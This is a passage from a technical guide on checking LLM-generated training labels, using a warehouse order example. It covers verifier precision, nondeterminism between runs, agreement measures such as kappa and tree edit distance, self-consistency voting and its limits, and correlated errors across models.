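| 20% | 240 | 160 (67%) | 760 | 40 (5.3%) |
| 50% | 450 | 400 (89%) | 550 | 100 (18.2%) |

The checker is equally good in every row. In the first row, most of its flags are wrong because there are 19 times as many sound solutions as flawed ones. In the last row, most of its flags are right, but a much larger share of the kept solutions are flawed.

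Whether to reduce false alarms or catch more flawed solutions depends on what happens to the flagged solutions. If people review them, false alarms waste the most time. When 5% of solutions are flawed, halving the false alarm rate raises the share of correct flags from 30% to 46%, while catching every flawed solution raises it only to 34%. If the engineer deletes flagged solutions without review, the catch rate matters more. When 20% of solutions are flawed, raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% cuts the share of flawed solutions in the kept batch from 5.3% to 2.7%.

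Nie and colleagues give a formula for the opposite situation, in which sound solutions are rare and people review everything the checker keeps. Let p be the share of sound solutions, c the share of flawed ones caught and f the share of sound ones rejected. The number of solutions to review for each sound one found is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f))

With the checker above, the ratio is about 1.06 when p = 80% and about 12 when only 2% of the solutions are sound. Repeated sampling on hard orders could produce a ratio near 12.

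For ordinary data, the share of flawed solutions may be close to that in the top row. Wu and colleagues used OPV to estimate that about 7% of the solutions in a widely used training set, filtered only by final answer, were flawed positives. At that rate, 1,000 solutions would contain 70 flawed ones. A checker that performed as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did on ProcessBench would catch about 60 of them and raise 28 false alarms, so 68% of its flags would be right. A checker with GPT-5.5's rates on advanced proofs would catch 51 and raise 196 false alarms, so only 21% of its flags would be right. Both calculations are probably optimistic, because flaws are harder to detect when the final answer is correct.

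A second checker can filter out false alarms. In the 5% case, if another checker with the same error rates reviews the 135 flags, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it confirms 32 of the 40 correct flags and about 10 of the 95 false alarms, so 77% of the confirmed flags are right. But 18 flawed solutions then remain in the batch instead of 10. Running the same model twice would help less, because both runs are likely to flag the same sound steps.

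## Measuring how much the output changes between runs

A model may give different answers to the same input. If it labels an order [3,0,4,2,3] on Monday and [3,4,0,2,3] on Tuesday, the engineer knows without a gold label that at least one label is wrong. To interpret such changes, the engineer needs to know what causes them.

### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

The most familiar cause of differences between runs is sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes it, but small rounding differences remain. Graphics processors (GPUs) round every intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on the batch, the set of prompts that the GPU processes together. A customer of a shared service can't control either.

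In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities change between runs. They ran each test prompt 50 times on four types of GPU, with batches of 2 to 16 prompts and models of mostly 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The pattern was similar for every model and GPU, and larger batches increased the variation.

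The formula from the first section that turns scores into probabilities explains the pattern. With two candidate tokens at temperature 1, it gives the first token the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)))

Suppose rounding raises the difference z₁ − z₂ by 0.1. A probability of 0.50 becomes 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 only becomes 0.991.

At temperature zero, the change affects the output only if it makes a different token the most likely. If "4" has a probability of 0.501 and "2" has 0.499, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and the model then chooses every later token based on different text. Fu and colleagues suggest that token probabilities from a single run could therefore predict how much the output will vary between runs. For each count, the engineer could log the gap in probability between the two most likely digits and treat a narrow gap as a warning that the count may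 change.

Providers can also revise a model without changing its name. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) notes that such a revision can look just like random variation. Sending the same orders every week helps separate the two, because a revision is more likely to cause a lasting shift in many answers at once.

Finally, the software that runs the model can be faulty. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (*EKKA*, 2026) studied 70 resolved faults in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running open-weight models. Despite these faults, the programs kept returning answers without raising an error. About 44% of the faults showed up as lower benchmark accuracy, and others produced nonsense, inconsistent answers or malformed JSON.

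In one case, vLLM wrongly limited how much of the earlier text every layer of Google's Gemma 3 could use. Accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months looking for the cause. In a restaurant order problem, the model correctly calculated $15, $3 and $2 for the three kinds of food, but then added them as 15 + 15 + 15. Its final total was $100, while the same model in a reference program gave $29.

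Repeating the prompt on the same server would probably not expose this fault, because it affects every run. The engineer should also run some orders through a reference program and compare the answers. Gu and colleagues' tool, Ekka, automates the search for the cause by comparing intermediate values in the two programs. On 17 known faults, its first attempt included the faulty component among its top three suspects 80% of the time. It also diagnosed four unresolved faults.

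### A protocol for repeated runs

The engineer could reasonably start with ten runs on each of the 200 orders that already have gold labels, so that stability can be compared with correctness. Ten runs will reveal frequent changes but miss many rare ones. If an order has a 5% chance of getting a different answer on each run, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten runs will give the usual answer.

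Testing more orders also makes the estimate more precise. If 20% of orders are unstable, a random sample of 200 estimates that share to within about 5.5 percentage points (a 95% margin), compared with about 17.5 points for a sample of 20. Sarkar ranked eight models by stability using only 3 to 22 prompts per model, then repeatedly resampled the prompts. The least stable model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, but the top two each kept their rank in only 68%.

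The engineer should hold these things fixed:

- the prompt, the schema and the input
- the model version, provider and sampling settings
- the token limit and the time limit for a reply

Caching should be off, because a cache returns a stored answer and makes any model look stable. On a shared service, it also helps to spread the runs over several days so that they cover different loads.

Time and token limits can distort the results. Sarkar first concluded that two families of models were inaccessible, then withdrew the claim after finding that the test program had timed out at 60 seconds. In a later check, eight of eleven models failed to return valid JSON within 1,500 tokens, but all eight succeeded with 8,000.

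For every run, the engineer should save the raw output, the date, all the settings and any failure. The comparison should use first attempts, because retries and repairs can hide instability. Four of the eight models Sarkar tested disappeared from the provider's service within ten weeks of the test, so nobody can repeat the full test there, but researchers can still run new analyses on the saved outputs.

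If a language model scores the outputs, its scores can vary as well. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) measures this separately by scoring each saved output five times.

### Measures of agreement

The exact repeat rate is the share of orders for which all runs return the same record. It tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so it is comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

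Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. Ten runs form 45 pairs. If nine runs give one answer and the tenth gives another, 36 pairs match and the agreement is 80%. If the runs split evenly between two answers, it is 44%. A failed run should count as matching nothing, since leaving it out would make the model look more stable than it is.

Either measure can cover a whole record or a single field. Suppose five runs on the warehouse order return these sensors and counts:

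| Run | Sensors | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scales, pressure | `[3,0,4,2,3]` |
| 2 | scales, pressure | `[3,0,4,2,3]` |
| 3 | scales | `[3,0,4,2,3]` |
| 4 | scales, pressure | `[3,0,2,4,3]` |
| 5 | scales | `[3,0,4,2,3]` |

Only 2 of the 10 pairs match on both fields, which makes the model look very unstable. Field by field, the agreement is 40% for the sensors, 60% for the counts of bins 3 and 4, and 100% for the other three bins. From this breakdown, the engineer knows to check how the prompt describes the pressure sensor and whether the model confuses bins 3 and 4. The Jaccard overlap described earlier also gives partial credit when sensor selections partly match.

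Raw agreement can be high simply because one label is common. Cohen's kappa, the unweighted form of the kappa described earlier for ratings, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two runs mark 100 orders as fragile or not:

| | Run 2: fragile | Run 2: not fragile |
|---|---|---|
| **Run 1: fragile** | 6 | 4 |
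| **Run 1: not fragile** | 4 | 86 |

The runs agree on 92 orders, so pₒ = 0.92. Each run marks 10% of orders as fragile, so pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. If each run marked half the orders as fragile, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

When a label is rare, a different label on just one item can change kappa a lot. If run 2 had marked one more of run 1's fragile orders as fragile, kappa would have been 0.63. It is best to report kappa together with the raw agreement. With more than two runs, the engineer can average kappa over all pairs of runs.

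### Nested records and differences in wording

When a record contains other records, a value can be right but attached in the wrong place. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) gives the example of an address that belongs to a user but appears at the top level of the record.

Tree edit distance measures such differences. It treats each record as a tree and finds the cheapest set of insertions, deletions and renamings that turns one tree into the other. *OpenClassGen* (2025) converts this cost into a similarity:

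similarity = 1 − (cost of the edits) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

Suppose an order contains a customer and a priority, and the customer has a name and an address. That makes five nodes. Moving the address out of the customer takes one deletion and one insertion, so the similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, adapted the method to language models' JSON. Their measure, STED (semantic tree edit distance), works as follows:

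1. It normalises field names, so that "userName" and "user_name" match.
2. It compares text by meaning and numbers exactly.
3. At each level, it pairs the items in the two records at the lowest total cost, whatever their order.
4. It converts the cost into a similarity between 0 and 1.

STED, like the order-free matching of invoice records described earlier, is unsuitable for the warehouse counts and plans. Because of step 3, it would treat [3,0,4,2,3] and [3,4,0,2,3] as identical.

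STED scores also drop only slightly when a record's contents are wrong. In tests by Wang and colleagues, records with changed meanings had an average similarity of 0.954, compared with 0.981 for records with harmless rewording. Scores varied enough within each group that you often can't tell from a single score which group a record belongs to.

Another problem with the paper's overall consistency score is that it depends on how much the similarities vary, not on how high they are. If every pair of runs had a similarity of 0.5, the score would be a perfect 1. The paper also defines the average similarity over all pairs, which doesn't have this problem.

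Normalising wording before the comparison makes sense when the program that uses the record treats the different wordings the same way. The difference in capitals between "go to bin 3" and "Go to bin 3" shouldn't count as instability if the controller accepts both, but it is a real failure if the controller accepts only one.

Normalisation can also merge things that are different. Sarkar's normaliser deleted characters outside the basic Latin set, which turned 152 names into empty text and made some distinct names look identical. The engineer should therefore report agreement before and after normalisation.

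### Changing what should not matter

Repeating an identical prompt measures random variation, but a model can give the same answer every time and still be influenced by something irrelevant. GPT-4's preference for the second of two routes, described in the first section, is an example. Perturbation tests check for this by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the answer.

| Test | What a changed answer suggests |
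|---|---|
| Repeat the identical prompt | random variation from sampling or rounding |
| List the available sensors in another order | a preference for certain positions |
| Put the fields of the schema in another order | dependence on what the model has already written |
| Reword the customer's order | reliance on particular words, or an ambiguous order |

The engineer needs both kinds of test because answers to a changed prompt also vary at random. Suppose two runs of the same prompt agree on 95% of sensor selections, and two runs with the sensors in different orders agree on 80%. Random variation explains about 5 percentage points of the 20% disagreement, so the order of the sensors probably explains most of the other 15.

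A test of how much harmless prompt changes affect the output must use only changes that are irrelevant to the task. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, made 64 versions of a prompt by switching six parts on and off. One part contained the classification rules, so some versions gave the model less information. That design shows which instructions matter, but it doesn't isolate sensitivity to harmless changes.

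### What annotation studies found

Nakamura and colleagues also tested plain repetition. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had seven open-weight models label each text ten times at temperature 1. Three doctoral students labelled the same texts. The table shows the share of texts whose label changed at least once in ten runs.

| Model | Humans agreed | Humans disagreed |
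|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-OSS, Llama and the larger Qwen model gave unstable labels significantly more often on disputed texts. For these models, an unstable label is a reason to check whether the text or the instructions are ambiguous. The larger Gemma model gave 98% of the disputed texts the same label every time, so a stable label from it is only weak evidence that a text is clear.

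Clearer instructions can remove some of the ambiguity. For one of the 14 studies, longer and clearer instructions raised the human coders' chance-corrected agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans, though two small models did worse.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) describes dhAIBench, a tool that tests models on language-labelling tasks. It saves the settings and every attempt, and measures repeatability as the kappa between pairs of runs. In one experiment, three models classified 115 uses of the word "like" at several temperatures.

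| Model | Kappa at low and medium temperatures | At the highest temperature tested |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro with reasoning | about 0.77 to 0.80 (0 to 1) | both runs failed entirely (1.5) |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.89 to 0.92 (0 to 1) | 0.74, with 28 of 345 answers failing (1.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 (0 and 0.5) | 0.88, with one failed answer (2) |

The numbers in brackets are temperatures. DeepSeek and GLM were not fully repeatable even at temperature zero. Most failures at high temperatures happened because the models could no longer write valid JSON, so a test that dropped unreadable answers would have missed the worst effect. Gemini was the most repeatable of the three, but its labels were less accurate.

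Sarkar tested a task closer to the warehouse plans, in which models had to list the rules and conditions in a prompt. Most of the items carried explicit marks, and the models had been told to copy them. Even so, the average overlap between lists from identical calls ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 across models. For 72% of prompt-model pairs, the runs did not all list the same items.

When two runs differed, the most common reason (49% of cases) was a different number or mix of item types. Only 19% of the differences came from names alone, so standardising names would have left most of the differences.

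### Why stable labels can still be wrong

If the labels change between runs, a second engineer who regenerates the batch will train the controller on different data and may credit a better result to a change in the training method. Saving the labels preserves one batch but doesn't make the labelling process repeatable.

Disagreement between runs also sets a minimum error rate. When two runs disagree about a count, at least one of them is wrong, so if the pairwise agreement is a, the average error rate is at least (1 − a)/2. With 90% agreement, for example, at least 5% of the counts are wrong. Even if the runs always agree, the true error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

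Runs can agree and still be wrong, because they share the same model, prompt and software, so a misreading or a fault can produce the same error each time. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and called an answer stable if it appeared at least nine times. At temperature 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B gave stable answers to 98% of the questions, and 18% of all its answers were stable and wrong. For Mixtral 8x7B, the figures were 99% and 29%.

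Sarkar found a similar mismatch between stability and accuracy in two Mistral models. The larger model was slightly more stable (an overlap of 0.80, compared with 0.77) but found only 84% of the marked items, while the smaller one found 94%. Choosing by stability alone would have meant picking the less accurate labeller.

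## Whether agreement between repeated answers shows that they are right

Developers often run a prompt several times, keep the most common answer, and treat the share of runs that gave it as a measure of confidence. If eight of ten runs return [3,0,4,2,3], they record that label with 80% confidence. The most common answer is often better than the answer from a single run, but 80% agreement doesn't mean it has an 80% chance of being right.

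### How voting works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this method, called self-consistency, for questions that need reasoning. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model to reason step by step before it answers.
2. Sample m solutions at a temperature above zero.
3. Extract the final answer aᵢ from each solution and ignore the reasoning.
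4. Keep the answer that appears most often.

In symbols, the result is

argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise. On school maths problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method relies on a hypothesis about errors. Different sound solutions should reach the same answer, while faulty ones should go wrong in different ways and disagree.

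The simplest case has only two possible answers. Suppose each of five independent samples is right with probability p. The vote is right if at least three samples are, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose a label has two possible values and a model samples it five times independently. If each sample has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time. With 25 samples, the figures are about 98% and 15%. Voting therefore makes the model's more probable answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right, and adding samples increases this effect.

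Whether voting helps on an order depends on p for that order, the chance that a single answer to it is right. Suppose the model is always right on half of the orders and right 40% of the time on the other half. A single answer is then right 70% of the time on average, but a majority vote of five answers is right on only 65.9% of the orders.

### Scattered and shared wrong answers

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. The right answer wins if it appears at least twice, which happens in 66% of votes with five samples and in nearly all votes with 25. If the wrong answers are all the same, a vote of 25 samples is right only 15% of the time. The model's accuracy is 40% in both cases, so the difference comes from how its errors are distributed.

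Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with the collision index, the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose six samples of an order are wrong. If five of them return [3,4,0,2,3] and one returns something else, the index is (5 × 4 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5), or about 0.67. If all six differ, it is 0. The engineer needs gold labels to know which samples are wrong, so the index describes a model's errors on test orders but can't flag an error on a new order.

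### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Many current models reason at length before they answer, which might make their errors more or less scattered. Althoubi tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else, which avoids the differences in size and training that arise when comparing separate models. The study also included two Olmo and two Gemma models. Counting each Qwen3 model once per mode, it covered eight configurations and 74,944 samples on five benchmarks.

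The collision index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks each. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter model. Its last two columns give the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right.

| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
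|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME (maths) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC (maths) | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA (science, four options) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general, ten options) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

In four of the ten comparisons, the difference taken alone could be due to chance, and the large difference on AMC rests on very few problems. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence. Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the test on problems that produced at least two errors both with reasoning on and with it off. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

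When a model's wrong answers agree with each other more often, voting is less likely to correct them. But this matters mainly on problems where most samples are wrong, and reasoning made that group of problems 2.7 times smaller on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for models both with and without reasoning.

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident, using eight model configurations on five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, so it had little chance to help. In Qwen3 8B, high confidence, measured by the probability of the answer token, was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off but of a wrong answer with reasoning on.

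### What a high share of agreement is worth

Voting can't catch an error that appears in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the answer at temperature zero and 15 further samples are all wrong and all have the same meaning. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

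Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that flags answers whose meaning varies between samples. Its ROC-AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones, about as good as guessing or worse. It can do worse than guessing because right answers sometimes vary more than self-consistent errors, which by definition don't vary.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often repeated answers agree strongly but are wrong. In a university course, 53 students collected 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. Agreement was always positively but weakly correlated with correctness (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59).

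The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers. In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and when it wrote out its reasoning, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Some GPQA questions have faulty gold labels, so the true error rates may be a little lower.

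GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a small test of newer ones gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7's repeated answers reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those agreed answers were wrong. The error rate was 20% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some of this agreement comes from the layout of the question. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer for only 35% of the questions. The model also chose option D about 16% of the time, wherever the right answer was. An engineer who chooses sensors by majority vote over a model's answers should therefore list the sensors in a different order for each sample.

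Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much of the agreement behind wrong votes needs a special explanation. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a set of samples in which the most common answer is wrong.
2. Use other sets of samples for the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer.
3. Simulate independent samples with those probabilities, and keep the simulated votes that also come out wrong.
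4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated votes by the average agreement in the real ones.

A result near 100% means that the samples behave like independent draws from a distribution in which one answer is more likely than the others, so more samples only show more clearly which answer the model gives most often. For five open-weight models, the result was about 100% on both GPQA and AIME. For Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it was 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

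The unexplained part of the gap for GPT-4.1 may come from how the data were collected. The students wrote their own prompts, so the probability of each answer could differ between students. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the probabilities to vary between sets of samples, the simulation more than accounted for the gap on AIME. They can't separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts. They describe agreement as "graded evidence" rather than certification.

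If a model returns [3,4,0,2,3] for an order 60% of the time and the right list 30% of the time, the most common answer in ten samples will usually be the wrong list, and in a thousand samples it almost certainly will be. More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model returns each list, but they don't show which list is right.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports that majority voting over 64 samples per question lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of GPQA questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Most of the losses were small because the model seldom got those questions right even without voting, while a few questions gained as much as 66 to 70 percentage points.

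Agreement didn't identify the questions on which voting would hurt. On the questions where samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's rate was lower than on its low-agreement questions. Bahuguna doesn't settle the cause. Althoubi suggests that reasoning concentrates the errors, but that can't be the whole explanation, because neither model was trained to reason at length.

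### Where voting helps, and when to overrule it

Voting works well against occasional slips. If a model usually reads an order correctly but sometimes miscopies a count, its errors will rarely match, so the correct reading usually wins the vote. In Althoubi's tests, voting led to a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of the problems that a model mostly got right, and it raised the reasoning models' accuracy on AIME by about nine points. Agreement also ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well across the pooled benchmarks, with a ROC-AUC between 0.81 and 0.96 for the Qwen3 models. To learn how reliable 80% agreement is for warehouse orders, the engineer can check how often the vote is right at that level on the orders with gold labels.

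Agreement can also save computing time. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree. The rule used 60% fewer samples than a vote over a fixed 50 samples, with the same error rate, but it accepts the same wrong answers as that vote.

When a vote looks doubtful, the engineer may want another method to overrule it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested such overrides with three open-weight reasoning models on 150 competition maths questions. They took a majority vote over 16 sampled answers, then collected eight more answers by another method. If enough of the eight agreed on a different answer, that answer replaced the one that had won the vote.

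The change in accuracy is (R − D) / N, where R is the number of wrong votes that the method corrects, D is the number of right votes that it spoils, and N is the number of cases. The results depended on where the eight answers came from:

- **More reasoning by the same model** rarely changed the vote. When the study required seven of the eight answers to agree, it never did.
- **Programs written by the same model** and then executed did better. When six had to agree, they corrected 2.6 votes per 100 cases and spoiled none. When five had to agree, they corrected 2.8 and spoiled 0.7.
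- **A more accurate model** corrected up to 9 votes per 100 cases. But the combination never clearly beat that model on its own, even when the more accurate model voted with only its eight answers.

Choosing more carefully among the original samples also helps only when one of them is right. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared somewhere in the 16 samples in 87.7%. So when the vote was wrong, the samples included the right answer only 43% of the time. For warehouse orders, these results favour trying a better model first, then having the model write a short program that calculates the counts.

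### Voting across different models

Since one model tends to repeat its own mistakes, voters with different habits might do better. The benefit depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If N voters have an average error correlation of ρ between pairs, they carry about as much information as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. Adding voters helps less and less, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, here about 3.3. The paper tried to lower the correlation by giving each attempt by the same model a different reasoning strategy, and concluded that this doesn't work.

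Using different models lowers the correlation between errors but doesn't remove it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models that judged other models' answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

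In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge beat every method of combining the panel's verdicts on three of four datasets. Choosing one judge per model family didn't help, because judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested every group of three from 30 models on a general knowledge benchmark. The group's vote beat its strongest member in only about 10% of the groups.

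*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a larger panel of 15 models, which answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, better than 11 of the models but worse than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

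Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's result to these shared errors. The weak models probably also contributed, because the vote of a model with 58% accuracy counted as much as Gemini's. They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group as a whole had the knowledge to answer them. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time, so this figure is weak evidence for that conclusion.

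Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Their questions had no list of options, which leaves more ways to be wrong, and they defined an error more strictly. Warehouse counts are more like these questions. Because 1,819 wrong lists add up to 12, two models will seldom return the same wrong list by accident. If they do, the likely cause is something they share, such as an ambiguous order or a mistake in the prompt.

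*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (Saluru, 2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on 172 questions about videos. A vote among the three runs scored 77.4%, while the average run scored 78.3%, a difference of about two questions. The best run scored 80.2%, but comparing the vote with that run is unfair because nobody knows in advance which run will be best.

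Saluru then sent Claude Opus 4.8 the 31 questions on which the runs disagreed and used its answers instead, which raised the score to 82.0%. On a larger set of 1,001 questions, the same procedure beat the best Gemini run by 1.4 points. It can't correct a wrong answer that all three Gemini runs gave.

### Voting on records and lists

Self-consistency was designed for answers such as a number or an option letter. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this makes it unsuitable for complex outputs that must satisfy constraints. A warehouse record is such an output, so the engineer has to decide what to compare across samples when counting votes.

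Suppose three samples return the counts [3,0,4,2,3], [3,4,0,2,3] and [0,4,4,1,3]. Each list adds up to 12. A majority vote on each position gives [3,4,4,2,3], which adds up to 16. This list matches none of the samples, and it would send the cart to collect four items from bin 2 that nobody ordered. Three valid lists produce an invalid one here because voting on each position separately ignores the required total of 12.

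**Whole-record voting** keeps the complete record that appears most often among the samples. It can't create a new combination of values, so the result is valid if the samples are. But it needs at least two identical samples. Suppose a record has 50 values, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. Only about 8% of samples will be entirely right, and a set of ten samples will include two or more entirely right ones only 18% of the time.

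**Field voting with a validity check** means voting on each value, then testing the combined record. In the 50-value example, it would almost always produce the right record. The check has to come after the vote because valid samples can combine into an invalid record. In *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026), a model read each clinical note three times, and a program kept the most common response for each type of event. The program then removed events with a missing or invalid status, including "unknown". This keeps the records valid but also deletes cases in which the model may have been right to abstain.

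**Choosing the most central sample** keeps the sample that is most similar to the others on average. For N samples and a similarity measure U, *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) writes the choice as

ŷ = argmax_y (1/N) Σ U(y, y′)

where y and y′ are both samples. If U is 1 for identical records and 0 for all others, this is the same as whole-record voting. A more gradual measure also gives credit to samples that nearly match.

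The table applies the three methods to the warehouse counts, with the sum of absolute differences as the distance between two lists. The last column adds two more samples, [3,0,4,1,4] and [2,0,5,2,3].

| Method | Three samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-record voting | three-way tie | five-way tie |
| Field voting with the sum check | `[3,4,4,2,3]`, rejected | `[3,0,4,2,3]` |
| Most central sample | three-way tie | `[3,0,4,2,3]` |

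With three samples, none of the methods finds an answer, and the engineer should treat that as a result. The engineer could force an answer by searching the lists that add up to 12 for the one with the most votes across all positions. But the right list and [3,4,0,2,3] tie with ten votes each, so picking one at random would produce an undetected error half the time. With five samples, the errors are scattered enough for two of the methods to recover the right list, although only one sample contained it.

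The most central sample can be a poor choice. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) warns that when answers form separate groups, the most central one may fall between them. Suppose seven samples give the count for bin 3 as 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 and 4. The value 2 has the smallest total distance to the others, but it fits neither of the two common readings of the order.

The right method also depends on how the program uses the number. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) notes that the most frequent value is best when only an exact match counts, the median is best for minimizing absolute error, and the mean is best for minimizing squared error. The most frequent value therefore suits a count, which must be exact. The median is better for an estimate, such as the minutes needed to fill an order.

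A language model can also read all the samples and write a combined answer. *Sherlock* (2025) compared this with having a model pick an existing sample. Writing a new answer can smooth out differences in wording, but it costs more. A model trained for judging often failed to follow the required format when it wrote the answer, and it did better when it only had to choose one.

Plans need different treatment because many different plans can be right for the same task. Suppose seven of ten samples are valid plans that visit the bins in seven different sequences, and the other three are the same wrong plan. Whole-record voting picks the wrong plan because it gets three votes and each valid plan gets one. Self-consistency relies on the opposite pattern, in which right answers agree and wrong ones differ. The engineer can first run every plan through the validator, then vote on how many items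 each plan takes from each bin instead of on its steps.

Interchangeable sensors cause a similar problem. If every sample includes the bin scales and one of three equally good pressure sensors, each pressure sensor may appear in only a third of the samples. A rule that keeps only the sensors found in a majority of samples would then drop all three, even though every sample included one. Grouping the interchangeable sensors before the vote avoids this.

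## How wrong labels affect the model trained on them

Some wrong labels will pass every check in the previous sections and reach the training data. The harm they do depends on how many there are and on whether they are wrong in the same way.

### Random and systematic errors

Label noise is random when a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the wrong options, and systematic when similar inputs get the same wrong label. A language model that occasionally miscopies a digit adds random noise to the warehouse batch, while one that confuses bins 2 and 3 adds systematic noise.

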